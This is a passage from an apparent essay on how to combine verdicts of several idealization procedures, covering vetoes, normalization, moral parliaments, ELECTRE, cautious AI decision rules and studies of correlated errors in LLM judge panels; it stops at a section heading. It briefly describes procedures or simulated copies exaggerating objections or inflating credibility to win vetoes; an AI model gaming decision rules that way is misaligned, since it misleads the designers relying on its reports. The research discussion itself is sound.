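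Sepielli is more hopeful about theories that one person considers together. He imagines a student who learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to people. She concludes that factory farming might be very serious, not that cruelty to people might be less serious than she had thought. Because her judgment about cruelty to people stays fixed, the views she is deciding between already share a scale.

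Idealization procedures that start from the same woman could share reference points in this way, such as how bad it is to lose a leg. But long reflection might change those reference points too. If a procedure results in animal suffering mattering a thousand times more than a broken promise, it may have raised the importance of animals or lowered that of promises. Its ranking would be the same in both cases, but its influence on a weighted average could be very different.

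Makins proposes to get the numbers from the person who has to choose. That person asks how much she would desire an option, supposing the theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Her answers are all on her own scale, so a theory she thinks unlikely can't outweigh the rest merely by using large numbers. This is attractive for moral uncertainty but awkward for idealization, because the woman's present desires would decide how much each improved version of herself counts, and she turned to idealization because she didn't fully trust those desires. She could answer that she is using them only to compare the procedures, but in the severe variant that comparison decides the outcome.

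### Ways to limit a dominant procedure

The simplest way to avoid comparing scores is to act on the single theory one finds most credible. In the ten-procedure example, one of the nine approving procedures would probably be the most trusted, and the proposal would pass however strongly the tenth objected. But this rule can't find a good compromise. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who is equally unsure whether a good life is one of pleasure or one of self-realization. She can choose a life of pleasure, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with nearly all the benefits of both. These scores fit her case:

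| Life | If pleasure is what matters | If self-realization is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 0 |
| Middle path | 9 | 90 |
| Seclusion | 0 | 100 |

The middle path looks clearly best, but neither theory ranks it first, so following the most credible theory never selects it. The rule's defenders can reply that "nearly all the benefits of both" relies on a comparison between theories that may be meaningless. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the rule, has suggested grouping the theories that one can compare and following the most credible group. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if no theories are comparable, someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism would still have to act as a utilitarian, so the result also depends on how finely one divides the theories. The rule has a further drawback for idealization, because a designer who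 follows one procedure has given up on combining them.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale the scores when theories aren't comparable. *Variance normalization* takes each theory's scores for all the options, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. One then takes the weighted average as before. If Rebecca averages the scores in the table as they stand, seclusion beats the middle path by 50 to 49.5, but only because the second column has larger numbers. Normalizing has the same effect as dividing the second column by ten. The middle path then averages 9, and the other two lives average 5 each.

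The idea is to give theories with equal credence "equal say". Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed doing this by making the distance between the best and worst options the same for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort everything into permissible and forbidden. If the worst outcome on a version of utilitarianism is ten billion people living in agony, Lockhart's rule would make telling a lie as bad on an absolutist theory as that outcome is on the utilitarian one. A 1% credence in absolutism would then settle nearly every decision. The standard deviation depends on all the options, not only the best and worst. It also measures how far a theory is from scoring all options equally, which would give it no influence.

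If the only options are the proposal and the default, variance normalization puts every idealization procedure's two scores exactly two standard deviations apart, whether they started as 0 and 5 or as 0 and −100. The weighted average then becomes a weighted vote that no longer reflects how severe an objection is.

With more options, severity can matter again. If the dissenting procedure scores one proposal out of a hundred at −100 and all the other options at zero, the gap between that proposal and the default is about ten standard deviations. If it scores half of them at −100, the gap is only two. A procedure that rarely predicts catastrophe therefore has more influence when it does, which seems right. Suppose each of the other nine procedures puts the proposal one standard deviation above the default. The dissenting procedure then blocks the proposal if its weight is above about 9%, so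 a weight of 5% is not enough.

Sepielli objects that rules of this kind impose a comparison from outside. If the theories' scores do compare, the rule may get the comparison wrong, and if they don't, he sees no reason why what we ought to do should depend on a formula someone has chosen. He adds that it makes little sense to be fair to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept that a theory can't suffer unfairness, but answer that variance normalization is a way to decide without bias when there is no true comparison, not a claim about what the comparison is.

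The set of options also affects the result. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. When the decision-maker notices that one option is really two, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, although nothing of moral importance has changed. They solve this by giving each option a size and splitting a divided option's size between its parts, but someone still has to assign the sizes. There is also a choice between measuring the spread over the available options and over all conceivable ones. MacAskill and colleagues favour the available options, partly because nobody could survey the rest, but say they are not confident.

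A designer could also limit the scores, which is an alternative to trimming as well. With a weight of 5% on the dissenting procedure, the proposal passes in the severe variant only if the lowest permitted score is above about −84. Bounded scores are the standard response to infinite stakes in ordinary decision theory, but they give strange results near the limit. Suppose a procedure would score a thousand deaths at −100 and a million at −100,000, and the designer sets the limit at −50. Both disasters now score −50. A 90% chance of the million deaths scores −45, so the procedure ranks it above a thousand deaths for certain. MacAskill and colleagues mention that bounds can also make the value of a present choice depend on facts about the past. For example, if the total value of history has an upper limit, saving a life today adds less the better the past has been. A defender can reply that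 every known alternative also has strange results.

In 2009, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a *moral parliament*, which replaces the calculation with negotiation. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary assembly in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. In a parliament of 100, a procedure with a weight of 5% would have five seats. Its delegates couldn't stop the proposal alone, but they could offer to support the others on matters they care less about in exchange for votes against the proposal. Strong objections would matter without a common scale, because each delegate compares only her own gains and losses. But a procedure whose objections are all extreme would have little to trade.

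A bare majority in the parliament might refuse to trade and ignore everyone else. To prevent this, Bostrom and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide, although the option with the most votes is actually chosen. This makes every vote worth winning and so protects small delegations, but only as long as the delegates believe that the lottery is real.

A designer could avoid the deception by using the *Nash bargaining solution*. Among the packages that leave no delegation worse off than the default, this rule picks the one with the largest product of gains, after raising each delegation's gain to the power of its weight. Rescaling one procedure's scores doesn't affect the choice. But the dissenting procedure's delegation can now block any package that includes the proposal and doesn't compensate the delegation enough, so the outlier again has a veto, this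 time over whole packages.

Bargaining also needs a default, as the unanimity rule does, and a delegation may threaten to support something the others hate merely to win concessions from them. On the instrument reading, it is hard to see why a compromise among delegates should be close to the truth. The parliament fits the constitutive reading better, because if weights are shares of authority, it is reasonable to want a division of influence that each procedure could accept.

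## Vetoes that hold only under conditions

With ten procedures, a unanimity rule lets any lone objection block a proposal, while a 90% bar lets none do so, however strong. Many people will want a rule in between, under which a lone mild objection fails but a lone forecast of catastrophe blocks the proposal. A conditional veto aims to do this by letting a lone dissenting procedure block a proposal only if a condition is met, which might concern the strength of its objection, how trusted the procedure is, or the importance of the decision.

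A rule that responds to strong objections gives someone a reason to produce them. A simulation of a woman reading for a thousand years probably isn't trying to defeat a rival simulation, but objections can be exaggerated in other ways. Copies in a debate may know how severe an objection must be to count, and word theirs to meet that threshold. A designer who dislikes a proposal can choose units that make one procedure's numbers large. Someone who reflects on a single subject for a long time may also come to believe sincerely that it matters more than everything else. That may not be exaggeration, but it would be hard to distinguish from the other cases.

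### Easier to stop than to start

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposing CEV has rules of this kind, but they apply to individual people's extrapolated wishes rather than to the verdicts of idealization procedures. He defines *coherence* as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, provided that strong disagreement doesn't counter it and that the wishes are neither spread (unpredictable) nor muddled (self-contradictory). For example, a man's wish is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

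Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. It therefore differs from a majority vote, and Yudkowsky says a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

He also wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, and he wanted the level of agreement required to depend on what the AI would do with it. The AI would need little consensus to rule out a narrow range of futures, but a lot to steer humanity into one. As the range narrows, the first requirement falls and the second rises. Preventing one particular plague would therefore need much less agreement than putting everyone under one particular constitution.

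Doubts about the extrapolation weaken the case for taking positive action more than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If muddle and spread are too great, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

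In the same document, Yudkowsky demoted the rules on coherence and influence. He had been confusing a good world to live in with an initial design whose main job is to find out what people would want in its place. He decided that the rules belonged to the good world and could appear in the initial design only if they didn't make it too hard to change, for example by requiring "unrealistic unanimity" before people could adopt better rules for making rules. He worried that people might never get rid of compromise if doing so itself took a compromise, so he thought even a softened veto could block too much.

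He gives no formula, so applying the rules to procedures means inventing one. A simple one is to add up the approving scores, multiply the objections by a fixed factor, and accept the proposal if the approval total is larger. The nine approving scores in the example total 40. If objections count double, the original objection comes to 20 and the proposal passes, while the severe one comes to 200 and blocks it. Any factor between 0.4 and 4 gives the same two results.

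Under this version, a procedure has a veto if twice its objection exceeds the total approval. One with an honest score of −10 could get a veto by reporting anything below −20. Approving procedures can exaggerate too, but they must add two points for every point the dissenting procedure adds. Yudkowsky's discount for spread offers some protection, because the designer could rerun the dissenting procedure with a different reading order and discount the objection if the verdict changed. She would not catch a procedure that exaggerates by the same amount every time.

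The designer has to choose the factor for objections, the discounts for muddle, spread and distance (which Yudkowsky calls ad hoc), and a scale for how much agreement each kind of influence needs. The scale is probably the hardest to choose, because it requires a measure of how narrow a range of futures is. A ban on every religion but one sounds like a prohibition, but it steers people into a very narrow range. Without such a measure, someone could rephrase a proposal so that it needs less agreement.

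A low threshold for vetoes can also rule out every option. Suppose any two of ten procedures can forbid an action. Two forbid culling a herd of deer, another two forbid moving it, and two more forbid leaving it to starve. Every option is now forbidden, including inaction, so the designer has to exempt the default from vetoes.

The high level of agreement required for positive action may also be hardest to reach where idealization goes furthest. The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian might treat their neighbours in much the same way but would design very different universes. On this view, coherence becomes harder as extrapolation increases. One commenter replied that extrapolation should be based on how people would respond to concrete situations they actually lived in, which would remove much of the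 influence of abstract ideals.

### A majority with a severity veto

ELECTRE is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once, such as cost, noise and safety. Bernard Roy published the first in 1968, and analysts have since used them to rank proposed extensions of the Paris metro, among other things. As Roy (1991) explains in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, one option *outranks* another if there are strong enough arguments that it is at least as good. The version known as ELECTRE IS has two main conditions:

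- The criteria on which the option is at least as good must carry a large enough share of the total importance. Roy suggests a bar between 3/5 and 4/5, and says that requiring unanimity "generally has no interest in practice".
- The option must not be worse on any criterion by more than that criterion's *veto threshold*.

Applying this to idealization means treating each procedure as a criterion and comparing the proposal with the default, which scores zero. In this example, all ten procedures have equal importance, the bar is 80%, and the veto threshold is 50 points. The original proposal passes, because nine procedures approve and the tenth puts it only 10 points below the default. In the severe variant, nine still approve, but the tenth's score of −100 is past the threshold and blocks the proposal. The default doesn't outrank the proposal either, since only one procedure in ten favours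 it, and Roy calls two such options incomparable.

ELECTRE also deals with faint reservations. Each criterion has an *indifference threshold*, and a loss no larger than this still counts as "at least as good". A loss beyond a higher *preference threshold* counts fully as opposition. Between the two thresholds, support falls linearly. With thresholds of 2 and 6, a score of −1 counts as full support and −4 as half support.

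The veto is abrupt. Two scores of −49 don't stop a proposal that the other eight procedures approve, but a single −51 stops one that the other nine score highly. ELECTRE IS softens this slightly by making the veto easier to trigger when the majority is weaker. ELECTRE III goes further by giving each comparison a *credibility* between 0 and 1. Let *c* be the share of importance in favour, and let *d* be the strength of an objection, rising from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold. Credibility starts at *c*, and each objection with *d* greater than *c* multiplies it by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*).

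If any negative score counts fully as opposition and the veto threshold is 50, nine approvals and one objection give these results:

| Dissenting score | Strength of objection, *d* | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| −45 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| −47.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| −49 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| −50 or lower | 1 | 0 |

With so large a majority, the credibility falls only in the last five points. If only six procedures approved, an objection would start to lower it at −30. The designer also has to decide how much credibility is enough to act on.

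Under these methods, every procedure can veto, but only with a severe objection, which makes exaggeration very effective. In the example, a procedure with an honest score of −10 can report −51 and block the outcome however strongly the others approve. Under the weighted version of Yudkowsky's rules, however, stronger approval from the others raises the size of the objection needed for a veto.

Roy's methods don't address exaggerated objections, because a criterion such as noise has no motive to exaggerate. For idealization, the designer could require each severe objection to name the harm and compare it with an agreed reference point, such as losing a leg. She could also limit how often each procedure may use its veto. If each could veto only one proposal in twenty, a procedure that calls everything a catastrophe would soon use up its vetoes, but so would an accurate procedure during a run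 of terrible proposals.

ELECTRE doesn't need a common scale for the criteria, since each veto threshold is in its own criterion's units. Roy also points out that the importance coefficients don't depend on how a criterion is scored. But if the designer sets the threshold at 50 for one procedure and 500 for another, she is judging those two scores equally serious. She is therefore still comparing the procedures, although only at one point on each scale.

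Separate thresholds let a designer distinguish trust from sensitivity. Roy allows a criterion of little importance to have a strict veto if there is a clear reason for it. A designer might give a procedure that checks only for irreversible harm little voting weight but a low veto threshold.

The full method needs an importance coefficient and three thresholds for each criterion, plus the bar, which comes to 41 numbers for ten procedures. Roy doesn't think the analyst is estimating true values for these numbers, because the decision maker's ideas about importance are usually vague and detailed questioning can disturb them. He recommends finding a range for each number, starting with the midpoints, and then trying combinations of extremes to see whether the conclusion changes. In the example, any veto threshold from 10 to 99 passes the original proposal and blocks the severe one. If the dissenting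 score were −45, the outcome would depend on the threshold chosen.

### A credence cut-off, then unanimity

A designer may care more about who objects than about how strongly they object. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, consider a person who has several probability functions and regards some as more reliable than others. She sets aside the ones that are too unreliable, then chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value under the rest.

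If idealization procedures replace probability functions and every procedure scores the default at zero, the proposal must score above zero on every procedure that passes the cut-off to beat the default. The rule then requires unanimity among those procedures.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a similar rule for an artificial agent that is unsure how its world works:

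1. Rank the models of the world from most to least probable.
2. Keep models from the top of the list until together they cover more than a set share of the agent's credence, such as 95%.
3. Follow the plan with the best worst-case result among the models kept.

The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who might be a human. It always does this if its own worst case has a value of zero, the lowest possible. Otherwise, it becomes more likely to defer as its estimate of what the mentor could gain rises. A designer of an idealization rule could similarly refer blocked proposals back to people.

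Suppose the nine approving procedures share their weight equally and the coverage level is 95%. If the dissenting procedure has a weight of 4%, the other nine cover 96% and the rule drops it. If it has a weight of 5%, the nine cover exactly 95%. The rule requires more than 95%, so it keeps the dissenting procedure and the proposal fails. If all ten procedures have equal weights of 10%, the rule keeps them all and requires unanimity. Lowering the level to 89% would drop one procedure, but which one is arbitrary because of how Cohen and Hutter break ties.

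A severity veto and a credence cut-off can produce opposite results. In the table, the dissenting procedure's score and weight vary, while the other nine procedures approve and split the remaining weight equally.

| Dissenting procedure | 80% bar, veto below −50 | 95% coverage, then unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Score −1, weight 10% | Passes | Blocked |
| Score −100, weight 10% | Blocked | Blocked |
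| Score −1, weight 1% | Passes | Passes |
| Score −100, weight 1% | Blocked | Passes |

Under the cut-off, a procedure gains nothing by reporting a larger objection, since a trusted procedure can block with a score of −1 and an untrusted one can't block at all. It would have to inflate the credence it is given instead. For example, copies in a debate might try to sound careful and well informed, which is another reason to settle the weights in advance.

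How the designer divides the procedures also matters. Suppose ten variants of one debate all reject the proposal and have a weight of 3% each. A rule that excludes every procedure below 5% removes all ten, although together they have 30% of the weight. If the other 70% belongs to a few heavily weighted procedures, Cohen and Hutter's coverage rule keeps nine of the variants, because the procedures it keeps must total more than 95%. Coverage therefore protects a group of similar dissenters better than a fixed minimum does.

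*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) includes an upper bound on the chance of harm that combines credence with the seriousness of the objection. Each theory about the world gets a score, which is its current probability multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts. The bound is the highest score divided by the product of δ and the true theory's initial probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound. A cautious agent could then refuse any action for which the bound is above a set tolerance.

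For example, if δ and the true theory's starting probability are both 10%, the divisor is 0.01. If the tolerance is a 10% chance of harm, a theory with a credence of 5% blocks an action when it predicts a chance of harm above 2%. A theory with a credence of 0.1% or less can't block anything, even if it predicts certain harm. Exaggerating the harm can increase a theory's power to block actions only up to a limit, because no theory can predict a chance of harm above 100%.

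The same paper gives a reason for choosing one cut-off over another. If the cut-off is below δ times the true theory's starting probability, here 1%, the true theory stays in the set throughout with a probability of at least 90%. Setting the cut-off this way requires guessing that starting probability. The theorem also assumes that the truth is one of the theories considered and that observations keep updating their probabilities. Idealization has no such stream of observations, so a designer who borrows the rule must justify the weights and the cut-off another way.

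### More procedures for bigger decisions

A fixed cut-off applies the same standard to a choice of wallpaper and a choice about the future of a species. The economist Brian Hill has developed rules in which the standard varies with the decision. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) starts from the maxim that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may play a role in a decision.

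*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) illustrates this with an urn of black and white balls. Someone has seen fifteen draws, nine of them black, and can bet on the next one. The bet wins $15 if the ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, so it is favourable if the chance of black is above 40%. She might reasonably accept it but have no settled view about a bet that wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million, although the odds are the same. Bewley's rule can't allow for this, because it uses the same set of probabilities for every decision.

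Hill's rule uses a nested family of sets instead. At low stakes, she might consider only chances of black between 50% and 70%, all of which favour the bet. At high stakes, the set might widen to chances between 35% and 80%, some of which count against the bet. She applies Bewley's unanimity test to whichever set fits the stakes. Raising the stakes can therefore remove a preference but never reverse it.

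Hill suggests that the sets could also represent ranks within a group. Cabinet ministers might have to agree on small matters, the whole government on larger ones, and all elected representatives on the largest. For idealization, a designer could rank ten procedures by how much she trusts them. The five most trusted would have to agree on minor decisions, the top eight on more important ones, and all ten on the most serious. If the dissenting procedure is ranked last, it can veto only the most serious decisions, where a score of −1 is enough.

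The difficulty is in measuring the stakes. Hill lists several possible measures without committing to one, including the worst outcome either option could have, the best outcome, and the largest difference the choice could make. If any procedure's worst score can set the stakes, the tenth procedure can report −100 instead of −10 and so join the group that must agree. If the best score sets them, an approving procedure that inflates its score to +100 raises the stakes and adds an opposing procedure to the group, which could then block the proposal.

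The designer could let only the five most trusted procedures determine how serious a decision is. The other five would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but a catastrophe that only the tenth procedure predicts would no longer make the decision count as serious. The rule would treat the original proposal and its severe variant the same way, and both would pass if the trusted five rated the decision as minor.

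Hill avoids this difficulty by assuming that the person is fully confident of how good each outcome is and unsure only of the probabilities. Idealization procedures differ on how good outcomes are, so they also differ on the stakes. A count of the people a decision affects would be harder to manipulate, but it ignores animals, and the disagreement may be about whether animals matter.

Small steps can also get round the rule. Hill considers a series of gradually larger bets, starting from no bet. After 100,000 steps, the $15 bet has become the $1.5 million one. Someone might accept every step but have no preference between the final bet and no bet. If the stakes are the largest difference a choice could make, each step involves only $15 and needs little agreement. If they are the worst possible outcome, the potential loss grows by $10 with each step, so more opinions have to agree. A designer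 worried about drastic changes made in small steps therefore has a reason to prefer the worst-outcome measure.

When the procedures in the relevant set disagree, we still need a way to decide what to do. Hill distinguishes two ways of making a choice that can't be avoided. One is to rely only on beliefs held with enough confidence for the stakes, as a government does when it bases climate policy only on what scientists are certain of. The other is to go on a hunch, like an entrepreneur who backs a venture without being convinced that it will succeed. In some cases, a person can avoid choosing. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill 2018) discusses leaving the decision to someone else, to one's future self or to nature, which is close to Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should call a programmer instead of guessing.

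Hill's rule needs an order of trust, a measure of stakes, and the levels at which more procedures join the group. A single order of trust may be too crude. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, gives the example of a central bank committee with two members, Laura and Ray, who estimate the chance that a rise in interest rates would do only limited harm:

| | Labour market | Property market | Both |
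|---|---|---|---|
| Laura, a labour specialist | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray, a property specialist | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Laura and Ray agree on 9% for both markets together, so any weighted average of their estimates is also 9%. But they agree only because each is pessimistic about the other's subject. If the committee trusts each member on their own subject and treats the two markets as independent, the chance is 81%. Under Hill's proposal, confidence in the same person can differ from one issue to another, so the group can follow Laura more closely on labour and Ray on property.

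Conditional vetoes could work in the same way. A procedure that gives a person close knowledge of animals' lives might have a veto over farming but not over inheritance law. With ten procedures and twenty subjects, the designer would have to set 200 levels of trust and decide which subject each proposal belongs to. A plan to build a slaughterhouse, for example, concerns animals, jobs and the price of food. A procedure with a veto over only one of these subjects could extend its power by presenting every objection as being about that subject, without exaggerating how bad anything is.

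## When the dissenting procedure is right

Letting one procedure block nine others makes sense if the lone procedure is right often enough, or if ignoring it when it is right does enough harm. A simple model based on the instrument reading of idealization quantifies both conditions.

Suppose ten procedures judge a proposal independently. Each approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and good and bad proposals are equally common. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. After nine approvals and one rejection, the odds are about 1,950 to 1 that the proposal is good, so the lone dissenting procedure is right in only about one such split in 1,950.

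### Setting the bar from the costs

How many approvals to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *G* be the gain from accepting a good proposal, *L* the loss from accepting a bad one, and *P* the probability that the proposal is good. If the default is worth zero, accepting the proposal beats the default on average when *PG* > (1 − *P*)*L*, or equivalently when *P*/(1 − *P*) > *L*/*G*. The designer should therefore accept a proposal only if the odds that it is good exceed *L*/*G*.

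| Approvals required | Good proposals blocked | Bad proposals accepted | Odds that a proposal is good if exactly this many procedures approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 4.7% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 7 | 12% | 1.1% | 22 to 1 |
| 8 | 32% | 0.16% | 209 to 1 |
| 9 | 62% | 0.014% | 1,950 to 1 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.0006% | 18,200 to 1 |

If the loss equals the gain, six approvals are enough. If the loss is 99 times the gain, eight are needed, and if it is 9,999 times the gain, all ten procedures must approve. At that last ratio, requiring unanimity gains an average of about 0.02*G* per proposal, while requiring nine approvals loses about 0.5*G*. At a ratio of 99, unanimity gains only about a fifth as much as requiring eight approvals, because it blocks so many good proposals.

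So the model supports unanimity for extreme stakes, but only because ten votes are not much evidence. With twenty procedures of the same quality, sixteen approvals would give odds of about 43,600 to 1, so a bar of 80% would be enough at a ratio of 9,999. With a hundred procedures, 61 approvals would be enough at that ratio. With ten procedures, even unanimous approval is too little once the ratio passes about 18,200, and the designer should keep the default or find more procedures. If the starting odds are lower, with only one proposal in ten good, every figure in the last column falls by a factor of nine, and a ratio of 99 requires nine approvals instead of eight.

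In the same model, trimming that requires every score except the lowest to be positive is equivalent to a bar of nine, and credence weights change nothing because the procedures are equally reliable. A severity veto can be a useful compromise. Suppose a procedure that rejects a proposal rates its objection as severe half the time if the proposal is bad, but only one time in ten if it is good. With a bar of eight, adding a veto for severe objections lowers the share of bad proposals accepted from 0.16% to 0.04% and raises the share of good ones blocked from 32% to 41%. Exaggerated objections would remove this advantage.

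In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) had 50 copies of one model, Llama 3 70B, answer multiplication problems, and accepted an answer only if enough copies gave it. Raising the required number of copies increased the share of accepted answers that were correct from 61% to 88%, but left more problems without an answer. They also prove that voting fails on deceptive questions, where copies tend to give one tempting wrong answer more often than the right one. On these questions, the chance that the group chooses correctly falls to zero as the group grows.

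### Nine approvals or one

The odds of 1,950 to 1 depend almost entirely on the assumption that the procedures are independent. Suppose instead that the nine approving procedures all repeat one judgment, for example because they are nine debates that open with the same speaker, and the other copies adopt that speaker's view. They then count as a single approval, and the odds are 2.67 × 0.29, or about 0.76 to 1. The proposal is now slightly more likely to be bad than good, although the vote is still nine to one.

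Many cases fall in between. The table shows how the odds change with the number of distinct judgments behind the nine approvals. It also gives the score below which a lone objection should block the proposal in the ten-procedure example. This threshold takes the average of the nine approving scores, 4.4, as the gain if the proposal is good and the tenth score as the loss if it is bad.

| Distinct judgments behind the nine approvals | Odds that the proposal is good | Lone objection should block if its score is below |
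|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,950 to 1 | −8,660 |
| 5 | 39 to 1 | −171 |
| 4 | 14 to 1 | −64 |
| 3 | 5.4 to 1 | −24 |
| 2 | 2.0 to 1 | −9 |
| 1 | 0.76 to 1 | −3.4 |

If all nine approvals are independent, the proposal should pass in both versions of the example, even when the tenth score is −100. If the approvals reflect four or fewer distinct judgments, the severe objection of −100 should block it, and if they reflect only one or two, so should the original objection of −10. These thresholds require a common scale for the scores, which the procedures may not provide. But the thresholds suggest that a designer choosing between a weak and a strong veto should first find out how much the approving procedures have in common.

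The usual argument for trusting a large majority is Condorcet's *jury theorem* (1785). If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider the theorem from the point of view of a person who asks several AI systems the same question. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. Yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases, so a dissenting vote is not a sign that something has gone wrong.

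The size of the dissent still matters. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Two advisers who agree, with nobody dissenting, are just as likely to be right, because in this model each dissenting vote cancels one vote for the majority.

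Shared causes of error limit the theorem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if voters err independently apart from a common factor, adding voters cannot push the majority's chance of error below the chance that this factor makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also shows that the vote share of *n* voters whose votes have a correlation of γ varies as much as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent by this measure to only about ten independent ones.

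Even a rare shared flaw can make unanimity less convincing than a split. Suppose that one bad proposal in a hundred has a feature that fools all ten procedures at once. Ten approvals now give odds of only about 11 to 1 that the proposal is good, instead of 18,200 to 1, because most bad proposals that get ten approvals have that feature. Nine approvals and one rejection still give nearly 2,000 to 1, because the rejection shows that the proposal lacks the feature. At a ratio of 99, the designer should therefore accept a proposal that one procedure rejects and refuse one that all ten approve, which is the reverse of the unanimity rule.

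This result holds only if the flaw would have caused the dissenting procedure to err too. If the flaw can cause errors only in the nine procedures that share a design, and the tenth rejects the proposal, the odds fall to about 4 to 1. The designer should therefore worry much more about a dissent from a procedure with a different design than about one from a procedure built like the rest.

### Shared errors among language models

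Nobody has measured how often idealization procedures make the same mistakes. The best available measurements are of language models, and they suggest that shared errors are common even among models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether models had the same developer or a similar size.

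That measure doesn't apply directly here, because two procedures that wrongly approve a proposal always give the same answer. A more suitable measure is how strongly one judge's errors predict another's on the same question, which Kohli (2026) used in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Equally accurate independent judges would have been wrong in only about 0.02% of unanimous cases.

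Some obvious remedies did not help. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and a panel with one model from each company was no more independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Weighting the judges by accuracy helped little, even when the weights were based on the correct answers. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Credence weights for idealization procedures would probably face the same limit, because reweighting similar judgments doesn't add a different one.

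With the same correlation of 0.39, ten idealization procedures would also be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. This figure describes how much votes vary, so it can't be applied directly to the table above, but it suggests that the rows near the bottom are more realistic than the first. The true correlation could be higher, since all the procedures start from the same person, or lower, if they involve very different kinds of reflection. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

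Kohli's test treated whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen as the correct answer, so a model that was right where most of them were wrong would have been scored as wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used questions whose answers were easier to check, reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% correctly, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

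### Findings that only one procedure makes

Majority voting is particularly bad at preserving discoveries. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had panels of language models look for faulty steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems, and checked the results against errors marked by human annotators. Of the steps flagged by a majority of the panel, 86–93% were faulty, but these made up only 38–63% of all the faulty steps, because the models rarely flagged exactly the same ones. Counting every step that any model flagged did better overall, despite producing more false alarms.

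An idealization procedure that objects to a hidden harm is like a model that spots a faulty step. The nine approving procedures may have considered the harm and judged it acceptable, or they may never have noticed it. If they never noticed it, their approvals are little evidence that the harm isn't real, but a vote counts them as though they were good evidence. The harm's severity doesn't settle which case applies, since a procedure can be the first to notice a small harm or a large one.

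If every objection could block a proposal, the designer would be using the unanimity rule again. Wang and colleagues tested a less strict rule, in which the models debate each other's findings. A finding stands if a majority endorses it after the debate, or if one model raises it and no other model contests it. On four of the six panels, this was more accurate than counting every flagged step. A designer could treat dissenting procedures similarly, by returning each objection to the procedures that approved the proposal and asking for an answer. An objection that none of them could answer would block the proposal, even if only one procedure had raised it.

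The exchange would help most when the dissenting procedure has found a fact or an inconsistency. It would help less when the procedures differ only in priorities, because the other nine could contest the dissenter's priorities without showing them to be mistaken. The exchange could also add conformity, as in the debates where models yielded to earlier speakers, so it would be prudent to record each procedure's independent verdict first. Wang and colleagues do this, and their panels gained a lot even when they consisted of three runs of the same model. But the researchers scored only whether the panels located the errors, not whether the explanations were correct.

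### Recognizing a correct minority

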